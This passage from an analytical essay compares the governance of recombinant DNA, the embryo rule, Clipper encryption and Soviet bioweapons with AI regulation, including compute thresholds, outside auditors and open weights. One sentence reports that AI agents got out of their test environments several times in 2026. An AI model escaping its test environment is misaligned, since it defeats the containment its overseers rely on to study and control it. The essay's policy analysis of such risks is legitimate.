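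The embryo rule has lasted, but it has required little sacrifice. It survived its first 26 years easily because it forbade something nobody could do. The past decade has been a better test, and the rule has held so far.

### How well do they fit AI?

Of the three disputes, the one over recombinant DNA most closely resembles the dispute over AI. The scientists feared accidents that could copy themselves, as people who worry about AI agents do. Sydney Brenner, one of the Asilomar organizers, warned that accidents in this field "are self-replicating and could also be contagious". AI companies' safety frameworks also resemble graded containment, since they call for stronger precautions as a model becomes more capable.

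But NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for the research. A biologist who ignored them might lose a grant, and few could do without one. AI companies get their money from investors and customers. The government is one of those customers and can refuse to buy, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but this threatens a company less if it has many other clients. Each company also sets its own thresholds, whereas NIH set one scale for everyone it funded.

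The commercial stakes are also much higher. In 1975 nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. Cobb argues that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality, and that with AI it's already too late to do much until the harm becomes overwhelming. The secret patent supports his point, since it shows how early commercial interests appear. But he wrote that in September 2025, the month California passed its disclosure law. Since then two more states have passed laws and six large companies have accepted outside auditors. These measures are modest, but they suggest that agreement is still possible, though harder, when a lot of money is involved.

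Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, just as only a few laboratories could splice genes in 1974. In both cases the technology soon spreads to many more users. Thousands of laboratories were using recombinant DNA within a decade, and open weights let anyone run a model that only a large company could have trained. A pause among the leaders gains less time if others can copy their work.

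Speed is a bigger problem. The guidelines came almost two years after the 1974 letter, and their first major revision took another 30 months. In the 20 months to November 2026, the length of task that AI models could handle grew more than twentyfold. Biologists could also test one strain of *E. coli* thoroughly and rely on the result for years, whereas AI companies replace their models so often that the evidence about one may be out of date before regulators act on it. And unlike AI agents, which got out of their test environments several times in 2026, a weakened bacterium doesn't look for a way out of the laboratory. The factor of 10,000 in the earlier example has no known equivalent for AI systems.

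The Soviet program is a warning for anyone who hopes to slow AI by international agreement. Soviet scientists attended a safety meeting in 1975 while their colleagues worked on biological weapons, and the treaty against those weapons had no means of inspection. Amodei's plan to pace AI development depends on outsiders being able to verify what companies, and eventually countries, are doing, which the biologists at the meeting never attempted. An accelerationist could cite the same episode as proof that rivals will cheat.

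The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in AI laws is roughly comparable to the embryo limit. Both are numbers that can be counted and recorded, and both stand in for something much harder to define. But embryos always develop at about the same rate, so 14 days means the same thing now as it did in 1984, while a computing threshold weakens as training becomes more efficient. Lawmakers also set the computing threshold when companies were already close to it, so AI is unlikely to have the 26 quiet years that the British had to get used to their rule.

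Of the three disputes, the one over encryption is most like the argument over open weights. Users could get other encryption whatever the US government did with Clipper, and nobody can recall an open model once it is released. Clipper also resembles the Trump administration's proposal for location features in exported chips. Foreign buyers may wonder what else an American chip can report and prefer one made elsewhere.

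Clipper also has a more encouraging lesson for people who want outside testing of AI. Blaze needed only a prototype and a published description to find a flaw that the government's designers had missed or tolerated. He was able to publish even though his employer was preparing to sell products that used the technology. Apollo Research's evaluators at OpenAI have agreed to tighter limits on what they can publish than Blaze faced.
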